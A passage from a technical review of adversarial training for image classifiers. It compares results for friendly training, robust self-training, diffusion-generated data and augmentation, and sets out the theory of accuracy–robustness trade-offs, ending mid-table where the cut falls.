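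In the experiments, natural accuracy kept falling as τ increased, while robust accuracy levelled off at about τ = 2. The table compares friendly training with standard methods on CIFAR-10 at a test radius of 8/255. The C&W attack optimizes the gap between class scores instead of cross-entropy.

| Training | Training radius | Natural accuracy | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only, WRN-32-10 | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
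| Friendly, WRN-32-10 | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, WRN-32-10 | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES (β = 6), WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| Friendly TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At the usual training radius, friendly training raised natural accuracy by about two points and changed robust accuracy very little. Zhang, Xu and colleagues go too far in concluding that robustness need not compromise natural accuracy, because their best natural accuracy here is 89.34%, while Levi and Kontorovich's ordinary network reached 95.43%. The figures for the standard methods come from earlier papers, so other differences in training may explain part of friendly training's gain.

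The tests did not include AutoAttack, and the choice of attack affects the comparison. Friendly training at 16/255 was 4.1 points more robust than adversarial-only training under PGD but only 1.9 points more robust under C&W. AutoAttack could reduce the advantage further or reverse it. For TRADES, the difference in robust accuracy at the usual training radius is less than a point under either attack, which is too small to rank the methods without a stronger test.

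*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) also combines early stopping with TRADES, allowing PGD two more steps after the first misclassification. The KL penalty then applies at the point where PGD stops, though PGD could often find a point whose prediction is further from the prediction on the natural image.

### Training on many radii at once

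*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) draws the radius ε for each training example from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, with extra weight on 0. It also gives ε to the network as an input. A small additional network turns ε into a scale and an offset for each channel of the main network's activations, adding 4.6% to the parameter count. The design resembles dual batch normalization, except that the scales and offsets change continuously with ε.

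In the main tests, the network receives the true attack radius as an input, so its best natural and robust accuracies come from different settings, as with dual batch normalization. Hou and Liu also report results with this input fixed, which show how the network performs as a single classifier. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with both attacks at 8/255. A dash means they list no AutoAttack figure.

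| Training | Natural accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius of 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% | 7.12% |
| Fixed radius of 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% | 17.95% |
| Fixed radius of 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| Fixed radius of 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 31.29% |
| Uniformly random radius, no ε input | 87.59% | 39.21% | – |
| Random radius, ε input set to 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% | – |
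| Random radius, ε input set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% | 25.28% |

Without the extra input, training with random radii gave a result between those for fixed radii of 4/255 and 8/255. This roughly fits the linear regression result of Javanmard and colleagues, in which including natural examples has an effect like weakening the training attack.

With the input set to 8/255, the network has higher natural and PGD accuracy than fixed-radius training at 8/255, but it is six points less robust under AutoAttack. The wider WRN-28-10 also does better than fixed-radius training under PGD (46.63% against 45.09%) and worse under AutoAttack (24.47% against 37.51%). Hou and Liu write that their network matches or beats the best fixed-radius network at every radius and under every attack, but their AutoAttack figures contradict this. Even their fixed-radius ResNet-18 loses nearly 12 points between PGD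 and AutoAttack, far more than is usual for adversarial-only training.

#### Raising the share of natural images

Hou and Liu control the proportion of natural images with a coefficient M. Each training example is left unperturbed (radius zero) with probability M/(M + 4), and otherwise gets one of four other radii with equal probability. The robust accuracies below are for PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

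| M | Share natural | Share at 8/255 | ResNet-18, natural | ResNet-18, robust | WRN-28-10, natural | WRN-28-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 92.08% | 43.45% | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 92.77% | 44.85% | 94.56% | 46.63% |
| 3 | 43% | 14% | 93.85% | 45.16% | 94.35% | 45.36% |
| 4 | 50% | 13% | 93.62% | 44.23% | 94.91% | 43.71% |

Raising M from 1 to 2 increased ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 1.4 points but reduced WRN-28-10's by 1.6. Hou and Liu report one result per setting, without error bars, so either change could be mostly variation between training runs. Over the whole range of M, WRN-28-10 lost 4.6 points, falling at every step, which is harder to attribute to chance. ResNet-18 had no clear trend, and neither network had one on CIFAR-100, where natural accuracy rose by three to four points.

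Oddly, only the larger network lost robustness, whereas the wider network lost less than ResNet-18 in the comparison by Wang, Mo and colleagues. Raising M also replaces perturbed images with natural ones, a problem that Kurakin and colleagues' batches shared. Because ε is an input, natural images have their own scales and offsets, which may limit the harm they do.

The limited AutoAttack results are a stronger reason to doubt the comparison than any of this. Hou and Liu report them only for ResNet-18 at M = 3 and WRN-28-10 at M = 2, where accuracy is 20 and 22 points lower, respectively, than under PGD. If those gaps vary with M by even a few points, adding natural images could have the opposite effect from the one measured for either network.

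## Finite data: why correct extra examples can raise error, and what more images change

According to the containment argument, natural images are redundant if a network can bring its worst-case loss to zero. A network can come close to that on its training images, but no network does on test images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports results for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified every training image correctly, with and without an attack, but misclassified more than half of the test images under attack.

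If the attack found the worst points, adding natural images at any weight α could not have improved this network's fit to its training set. But many other networks would fit that set just as well and behave differently on new images, and extra examples can change which of these networks training produces.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, study this effect in a model that excludes other causes of a trade-off. A single predictor has zero error on both natural and perturbed inputs, the labels contain no noise, and every perturbation is consistent, meaning it does not change the distribution of the correct label. (The attack in the two-feature model is not consistent, which is why the trade-off there persists even with unlimited data.) Even so, adding correctly labelled perturbed points to the training set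 can raise natural error.

### The shortest vector that fits

The model is linear regression with fewer training examples than features, so many weight vectors fit the examples exactly. Minimum-norm interpolation picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm, which has no component in any direction that the examples leave undetermined. Neural network training also reaches some solutions more readily than others when several fit the data, but it is harder to describe which ones.

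Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three features. Let the true weights be (1, 0, 1), and let the only natural training example be (0, 0, 1), with label 1. The shortest weight vector that fits this example is (0, 0, 1). Its third weight is correct because the data determine it, its second is correct by luck, and its first is too low by 1.

We now add the perturbed point (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1, so the perturbation is consistent. The first two weights must add up to 1, and the shortest weight vector that does this sets both to 0.5. The first weight is closer to its true value than before, but the second, which was correct, is too high by 0.5.

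Natural error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label. If the features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, it equals the sum of the squared weight errors, each multiplied by the variance of its feature.

| Variance of features 1 and 2 | Natural error before | Natural error after adding (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 1 and 10 | 1 | 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 |

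The extra example halves the error in the first case and nearly triples it in the second. With these true weights, it raises the error whenever the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's. The example correctly determines the sum of the two weights, but the minimum-norm rule splits that sum equally, regardless of how much each feature varies among natural inputs.

### When extra points are safe

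The general result concerns the part of the true weight vector that the original examples leave undetermined. Split it into v, which the extra points reveal, and w, which stays hidden. With Σ as the covariance matrix of the natural inputs, Theorem 1 of Raghunathan and colleagues states that

natural error before − natural error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term is the benefit of learning v, and it is never negative. The second can be negative because errors along v and w may partly cancel, and learning v without w ends the cancellation. In the example, v = (0.5, 0.5) and w = (0.5, −0.5). Before the extra point is added, they sum to an error of (1, 0), so the second feature has no error. Afterwards only w is left, which puts an error of −0.5 on the second feature, where the variance is larger. With variances of 1 and 10, the formula gives 2.75 − 4.5 = −1.75, which matches the rise in error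 from 1 to 2.75.

Any one of three conditions is enough to prevent natural error from rising:

- The features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so that the length the rule minimises weights all errors in the same way as natural error does.
- The original and extra points together span the whole input space, so that nothing stays hidden.
- There is only one extra point, and the new direction it adds is an eigenvector of Σ. In the example, the eigenvectors are the directions of the single features. Adding (1, 0, 0) would have reduced the error to zero, and adding (0, 1, 0) would have left it at 1.

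A weaker condition is also enough for a single extra point. The point can never raise error if the hidden part of the true vector is an eigenvector, as it is here, and the largest variance is at most twice the smallest. Photographs are unlikely to meet the first condition, since neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

### A staircase and a straight line

A second example shows why the perturbed points might be misleading in practice. In the 2019 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues use inputs that are nearly always whole numbers but are occasionally slightly above or below a whole number. The correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so the true function is a staircase, flat around each whole number.

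Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ordinary training fits a straight line through them, which predicts 9 for an input of 9 and is almost always right. Robust training also requires the curve to be flat around each training input, which makes it look like a staircase. If training picks the curve that bends as little as possible, the curve stays flat beyond 4 and predicts 4 for an input of 9. The perturbed examples were all correct, but fitting this local detail made the model worse at predicting the wider pattern. In the 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues construct a family of such staircases in which the ratio of robust training's error to ordinary training's grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of steps.

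In simulations, the robust curve had the higher natural error with 40 training examples but the lower error with 25,000, because the larger training set covered every step. Adding random perturbations instead of the worst ones produced a similar trade-off in small samples. Correct constraints did harm only when satisfying them required a more complicated function. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the true function flat, robust training helped at every sample size they tried.

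Both papers report that on subsets of CIFAR-10 the gap in natural accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks as the number of images grows, and they suggest that it would disappear with enough data. This extrapolates well beyond the 50,000 images available. Tsipras and colleagues also found the opposite trend, with adversarial training doing best on the smallest samples. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement on MNIST to their own choice of starting weights, which made training more successful, but offer no such explanation for CIFAR-10.

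### Natural points added to perturbed ones

Theorem 1 does not depend on which points are natural and which are perturbed, so it implies that adding a correctly labelled natural example can raise or lower error on perturbed inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues neither draw nor test this inference. Suppose the training set contains the perturbed point (0, 0, 1), and error is measured on a fixed distribution of perturbed inputs. If the first two features of those inputs have variances of 1 and 10, adding the natural point (1, 1, 0) raises the error from 1 to 2.75. If both variances are 1, adding it lowers the error from 1 to 0.5.

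Worst-case error also differs from error on a fixed distribution, because an attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights. In the case with equal variances, adding the natural point changes the weights from (0, 0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 1), which halves the average error but increases the length of the weight vector from 1 to 1.22. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget can shift a linear prediction in proportion to that length, so the attacker can now shift it 22% further. Under the minimum-norm rule, an extra example never shortens the vector, because the shortest vector that fits all the examples also fits any subset of them.

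The reversed example also requires the natural point to add new information. The centre of a ball adds none if the predictor already fits the whole ball, but adversarial training fits only the points where PGD stops. In the linear model, natural images can therefore change the outcome most when the training attack covers the ball poorly. Several of the collapses in earlier experiments also involved weak training attacks, although deep networks may fail for reasons that a linear model does not capture.

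### Robust self-training

If the trouble comes from too few examples, more images should help, even without labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a procedure called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to a larger set of unlabelled images.
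3. Train a second network on both sets with a robust method such as TRADES.

The first classifier has no robustness, but it needs none, because it only has to label natural images.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure removes the trade-off in the linear model. It searches only among weight vectors that fit the labelled examples and whose predictions do not change under any allowed perturbation. It picks the one whose predictions on natural inputs are closest, on average, to those of the ordinary predictor. The resulting predictor's natural error is never higher than the ordinary predictor's, and its robust error equals its natural error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs, which determine the covariance matrix Σ.

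In the three-feature example with variances of 1 and 10, the ordinary predictor is (0, 0, 1), and the first two weights of a robust predictor must add up to 1. The closest choice is about (0.91, 0.09, 1). Its natural error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the ordinary predictor and 2.75 for the shortest vector that fits both points. The method gives the second feature little weight because that feature varies a lot in the unlabelled inputs.

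The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from the two papers. Carmon and colleagues selected the 500,000 unlabelled images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, using a classifier trained to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and reject everything else.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
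| Adversarial-only | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial loss | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES loss | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Consistency penalty on unlabelled images | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |

The new images raised both natural and robust accuracy, by 4.5 and 12.7 points with the adversarial loss and by 4.8 and 7.7 points with TRADES. Mixed training, by contrast, usually raised natural accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. Part of the 12.7-point gain may have a cause other than the new images, because the adversarial-only figures are identical to those that Mądry and colleagues published for their own network.

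Adversarial training lowers natural accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images, and it still lowers it by 4.6 points with them. The adversarially trained network reaches 91.8%, while ordinary self-training, which is the fair comparison because it uses the same images, reaches 96.4%. Raghunathan and colleagues found that robust self-training had higher natural accuracy than ordinary training at every sample size when ε was small, but the ordinary network in that comparison had no unlabelled images.

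The general robust self-training loss contains natural and adversarial terms for both labelled and unlabelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the unlabelled images need both terms. Ordinary self-training uses only the natural term and has no robustness. The consistency method in the last row only encourages stable predictions in each ball, and its natural accuracy is lower than that of TRADES without extra data. However, that method also ignores the pseudo-labels, so the comparison does not show that the natural term itself is necessary. An adversarial loss computed with pseudo-labels could have supplied the missing information.

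They also tested attacks that rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its size. Training on the worst of ten random changes of this kind raised natural accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it to 95.8% and increased robust accuracy from 73.9% to 75.1%.

### New images bring new balls

Adding an unlabelled photograph is, at least in principle, very different from adding the centre of a ball that the adversarial loss already covers. A new photograph almost always lies outside every existing ball, and robust self-training also trains the network on adversarial perturbations of it, so the network learns to resist perturbations in a region the training set had left out.

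In Carmon and colleagues' experiments on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, nearly all the gain from extra data came from the images rather than their true labels. SVHN has about 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. At ε = 4/255, adversarial training on the core set gave 94.7% natural and 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised these to 97.1% and 86.0%, while adding them with their true labels gave 97.5% and 86.4%.

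On CIFAR-10, training on 8,000 labelled images and 500,000 unlabelled ones gave higher robust accuracy than training on all 50,000 labelled images alone. The first 100,000 unlabelled images provided about half the gain of the full 500,000, and the method still helped noticeably when half of the unlabelled images were irrelevant. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently studied the same question with the same two datasets and source of extra photographs, and Carmon and colleagues describe its results as comparable to their own.

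Their theory explains why labels might matter so little. It assumes two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, scaled so that n₀ labelled examples are enough for reasonable natural accuracy. Robust accuracy then requires roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many examples, ignoring constants and a logarithm. With ε = 0.4 and a million dimensions per labelled example, that factor is 160. But all the additional examples can be unlabelled, because a classifier trained on the first n₀ examples predicts the remaining labels accurately enough for its mistakes to average out.

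None of these experiments added new natural images without attacking them. The closest case is the fixed split of Losch and colleagues, where robustness carried over only partly to the images that were never attacked.

### Generated images

Where no suitable collection of photographs exists, a generative model trained on the original training set can produce new images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. For CIFAR-10, they took a published model trained only on that dataset, generated images for each class, and used the class as the label. They trained the classifiers with TRADES at β = 5, so each generated image entered the loss both as a natural example and as the centre of a ball.

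In the experiments below, each epoch had 50,000 images, so adding generated images did not lengthen training. When up to a million generated images were available, 15,000 of the 50,000 were originals and the rest were generated. The classifier is a WRN-28-10, and ε is 8/255. The best epoch is the one with the highest robust accuracy on validation images.

| Generated images | Natural accuracy, last epoch | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
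|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.59% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 85.47% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 87.47% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 89.48% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 90.58% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 90.89% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.15% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Training with a million generated images raised natural accuracy by about eight points and accuracy under AutoAttack by nine, even compared with the best epoch of a network trained without them. The images also prevented the late drop in robust accuracy, which was nine points in the network trained without them. Over five training runs with a million images, both accuracies varied by less than 0.2 points.

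Using more than 500,000 images brought little further gain for this network and training time. A larger network, WRN-70-16, reached 93.25% natural accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained for longer with 50 million images. Wang, Pang and colleagues believe the smaller network lacked the capacity to use so much data.

Image quality also mattered. When the generator took only five steps, its images were far from the real distribution on a standard measure, and the classifier reached 57.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.35% for 20 steps. The generator's training data may matter even more. On Tiny ImageNet, images from a generator trained on that dataset raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.56% to 23.40%. Images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, and raised natural accuracy from 51.56% to 65.19%.

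The weight on natural images still matters when there are more images. Without generated data, robust accuracy by the end of training was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images, so the network had almost memorised its training balls. With more generated data, accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images. If the network can no longer fit every ball, the containment argument does not apply to the training set.

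Even with a million generated images, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered natural accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 62.32% to 63.35%. Raising β to 8 lowered natural accuracy further, to 90.25%, without improving robustness (63.19%). In the earlier TRADES experiments without extra data, robust accuracy was still rising at β = 5, the highest value tested.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) develops this approach into scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to results from many networks to predict how accuracy changes with scale. Its experiments varied the size of the network, the number of images and the quality of three generators. The networks used to fit the laws were trained on each generated image only once, so the laws measure the benefit of new images without the effect of repetition.

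### Crops, patches and CutMix

Ordinary augmentation is an easier way to get new training images. The usual kind shifts and crops each image and flips it at random. Cutout blanks out a region, CutMix replaces a region with part of another image, and mixup blends two whole images. The augmented images normally lie well outside the norm ball around the original, because even a shift of one pixel changes many pixel values by more than eight levels. They therefore add new balls, although the images at the centres are closely related to the originals.

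These methods often help ordinary training, but the first results in adversarial training were disappointing. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that Cutout and mixup did no better than stopping training early. Carmon and colleagues got essentially no improvement from Cutout or from AutoAugment, which uses an automatically chosen set of image changes.

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and its successor, *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), found an exception by combining augmentation with weight averaging, which tests a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest weights. With CutMix, the averaged network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose throughout training and ended well above the best result for any other augmentation. With Cutout, robust accuracy still fell late in training.

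The advantage disappeared when Wang, Pang and colleagues trained with a million generated images, also averaging the model's weights. The usual crops and flips gave 63.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 62.81% for CutMix and 63.30% for Cutout. None of the five alternatives they tried gave higher robust accuracy than crops and flips. They suggest that implementation details may explain the conflict with earlier results. Another possibility is that CutMix mainly makes up for a shortage of images, in which case it would add little here.

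### The remaining gap in natural accuracy

Bunzel's survey of RobustBench, which uses reference accuracies collected in July 2026, shows how much natural accuracy robust models still lose. The table gives the average difference between robust models and ordinary models of exactly the same architecture, and then lists the most robust model on each leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Difference in natural accuracy | Models compared | Most robust model, natural | Most robust model, AutoAttack |
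|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −7.92 points | 41 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | −4.04 points | 9 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | −13.96 points | 10 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | −8.52 points | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The averages include old models, and newer ones do better. ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 models from 2020 averaged 84.56% natural accuracy, while the newest, from 2024, averaged 91.42%. On ImageNet the average rose from 60.25% to 77.35% over the same period. Generated images probably account for part of the improvement on CIFAR-10, but architectures and training methods changed too. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data.

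The best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's tables has an accuracy of 91.00%, which is 12.2 points above the most robust one. (Some of the figure captions give a reference of 93.58% instead, without saying what it measures. Since it is higher than the best accuracy in the tables, it is not a safe basis for comparison.)

The comparison by architecture may still understate how much accuracy robust models lose relative to ordinary ones. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ norm used additional data, while many of the ordinary reference models did not. For ImageNet, Bunzel used reference accuracies from an original training recipe, although improved versions exist.

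The gap is smallest in the ℓ2 norm, where the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 95.51% accuracy on natural images and its reference has 95.34%. But the robust model is a WRN-70-16, and the reference is a WRN-40-8 because no published figure exists for an ordinary WRN-70-16. Ordinary self-training with unlabelled photographs had already reached 96.4% in 2019 with the smaller WRN-28-10.

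## Other natural images inside the ball

New photographs and generated images almost always fall outside the balls around the existing training images. If a natural image did fall inside the ball around another image, its effect would depend on its class.

Suppose each input is a single number, ε is 1, and the training set contains a cat at 0. A robust classifier must output "cat" everywhere from −1 to 1. A second cat at 0.5 doesn't conflict with the first, but it extends this region to 1.5, which can matter if a dog lies just beyond it.

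We now replace the second cat with a dog and vary the dog's position. A switch is the point where the classifier's prediction changes from "cat" to "dog".

| Position of the dog | Classifier | Natural error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | switch at 0.25 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | always "cat" | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | switch at 1.2 | 0% | 50% |
| 1.5 | always "cat" | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | switch at 1.25 | 0% | 0% |

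With the dog at 0.5, each image lies in the other's ball, so a classifier that labels both natural images correctly is not robust at either. Its mixed loss is 1 − α, compared with 0.5 for a classifier that always answers "cat". When α exceeds 0.5, the first classifier has the lower loss, so natural examples reduce robust accuracy from 50% to zero.

With the dog at 1.5, neither image lies in the other's ball, but the balls overlap, so no classifier can be robust at both. The natural images still do no harm, because they favour the classifier that switches at 1.2, which is as robust as the constant answer and has no natural error. For any set of images, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be robust at as many images as possible and still classify the others correctly, unless one of those lies inside a ball that requires a different label. A distance of more than ε between classes is therefore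 enough to keep natural examples from conflicting with the best robust classifier, although robustness at every image requires more than 2ε.

### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. For each training image and each test image, they searched the whole training set for the nearest image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the smallest distance they found, on the 0-to-1 scale.

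| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 levels in some colour value, so their balls don't overlap even at a radius of 16/255. Overlap therefore cannot explain why natural images lowered robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiments, including those where it collapsed. Overlap could still be a factor in Xie and Yuille's experiments, because the full ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them much more alike than the nine broad ones.

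Yang and colleagues then prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect natural accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against perturbations smaller than r. This classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves an image of a cat by less than r, the altered image is less than r from the original and more than r from every dog, so the classifier still labels it "cat". They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. The two-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues does not contradict this result, because its classes overlap.

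Standard networks can represent such a classifier, at least for the images in these datasets. Yang and colleagues showed this by deliberately including the test images in training. Using a mixed loss with twice as much weight on the adversarial term as on the natural term (α = 1/3), they trained a wide residual network that reached 100.00% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.99% under attack. Natural images evidently do no harm when the network can fit every ball, as the containment argument predicts.

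The usual trade-off returned when the test images were not available for training. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of the mixed loss with adversarial-only training, using ten-step PGD and the radii in the table above.

| Weight α on natural images | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, robust | Restricted ImageNet, natural | Restricted ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.51% | 43.51% | 90.33% | 82.25% |
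| 0.33 | 83.87% | 41.75% | 91.14% | 81.41% |
| 0.5 | 84.61% | 40.89% | 92.06% | 79.69% |
| 0.67 | 85.11% | 39.58% | 92.02% | 79.24% |

Robust accuracy falls steadily as α rises, although the classes in both datasets are many times farther apart than the attack can reach. On CIFAR-10, the mixed networks also started with a lower learning rate, which may account for some of the difference. The adversarial-only CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack but only 43.5% of the test images. Yang and colleagues therefore blame poor generalization. Their view is supported by the effect of adding dropout to TRADES at β = 6, which raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% without reducing natural accuracy. But dropout lowered the robust accuracy of the mixed network with α = 0.33 by 1.5 points.

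### What the distances leave open

A finite dataset can only overestimate the smallest distance between classes, because adding an image can reduce that distance but never increase it. Yang and colleagues accept that images from different classes may be close together in the full distribution, but they argue that such pairs must be rare, since they found none between the test and training images.

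A few images also had to be removed first. One SVHN photograph appears twice in the training set, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and another image was a mislabelled 1. Three Restricted ImageNet photographs appear under both the cat and dog labels. The distance between such duplicates is zero, so no classifier can match both labels, even without an attack. In SVHN, these errors affected three of 73,257 images, far too few to explain a loss of several points.

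The larger gap in the argument is that a robust classifier can exist without there being a way to learn it. Applying the nearest-class rule requires knowing every possible member of each class, but a learner sees only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of classification problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and proves that every learning algorithm's robust accuracy, averaged over the family, is below 51%. In each problem, the sign of one feature always gives the label, so a simple linear classifier learned from data reaches 100% natural accuracy. A robust classifier has to use other features instead, with a rule that varies from problem to problem. The family is artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that photographs are this difficult, but it does show that the existence of a robust classifier doesn't guarantee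 that training can find one.

### Images whose correct label changes

The distances also cover only images in the datasets. A ball contains many images that nobody has photographed or drawn, and a person might label some of them differently from the image at the centre. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such images for MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

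Their automated method starts from a test digit and looks for a similar training digit of another class. To find a close match, it rotates, shifts, shears and resizes the training digits. It then moves each pixel of the test digit towards the match by at most ε. The method uses no classifier, so the same images can test any network. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the ε limit.

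Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with an equal number of unaltered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Alteration | Share with a new label for people |
|---|---|
| Automated, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
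| Automated, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, but people's labels can evidently change at about half that distance. The two distances differ because MNIST contains only centred, tidy digits, and the altered digits do not closely resemble any of them.

Suppose a perturbation within the ball turns a 3 into what people read as a 5. The min-max objective still trains the network to answer "3", and robust accuracy counts "3" as correct. A network that has learned to ignore the perturbation therefore misclassifies the image but is scored as robust. Tramèr and colleagues call such images invariance adversarial examples, because the network's answer stays the same when the true label changes. The perturbation is also not consistent in the sense of the regression theory.

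An ordinary network gave the same label as people on 33% of the successfully altered digits at ε = 0.3 and 51% at ε = 0.4. For a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3, agreement was 0% and 16%. Across a series of networks, agreement fell as the training radius grew. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack improved agreement, but at large radii it stayed below an ordinary network's.

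Even a mathematical guarantee of robustness does not prevent the error. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at ε = 0.4. It gave the original label to 96 of the 100 automatically altered digits but agreed with people on only 63, because people now read most of the others differently. It agreed with people on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label, which is wrong for digits that people now read differently.

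Adding one of these digits to the training set with its new label would be like putting the dog at 0.5 in the one-dimensional example. Measured robust accuracy could then fall even though the classifier had improved. MNIST's natural images cannot correct the error because they include no such digits.

ε = 0.4 is a very large radius, and a smaller one would avoid many of these label changes. It would also leave the network open to larger perturbations that people hardly notice. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself, since such a measure would let a nearest-neighbour rule label every image correctly.

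On CIFAR-10, the problem may already exist at the standard 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* includes a small test in which people looked at AutoAttack images that had fooled a network with 74% robust accuracy. It estimates that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fit their original labels. If so, these images account for more than a third of that network's measured robust error. The estimate is rough, but it makes 100% a doubtful target for robust accuracy.

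### Hard examples

Natural images that are far apart in pixel values can still be close for a network if they share the features it uses to tell classes apart. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, give the example of a CIFAR-100 plate that looks like an apple. They call an image atypical if a network trained without it is much less likely to classify it correctly. About 40% of CIFAR-100's training images meet this criterion.

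A ResNet-18 adversarially trained without atypical images reached 92% natural and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. With all the atypical images included, it reached 85% and 44%. They helped natural accuracy on similar test images, which rose to about 40% during training, but robust accuracy on those images stayed near 10%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the harmful images are those that resemble another class, which is a looser condition than a dog image lying inside the ball around a cat image.

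*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Hyungyu Lee et al., *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10. The researchers ranked images by how often the network misclassified them during training, and called those with the most errors hard examples. They removed either the 10,000 hardest or the 10,000 easiest of the 50,000 training images.

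| Training images removed | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
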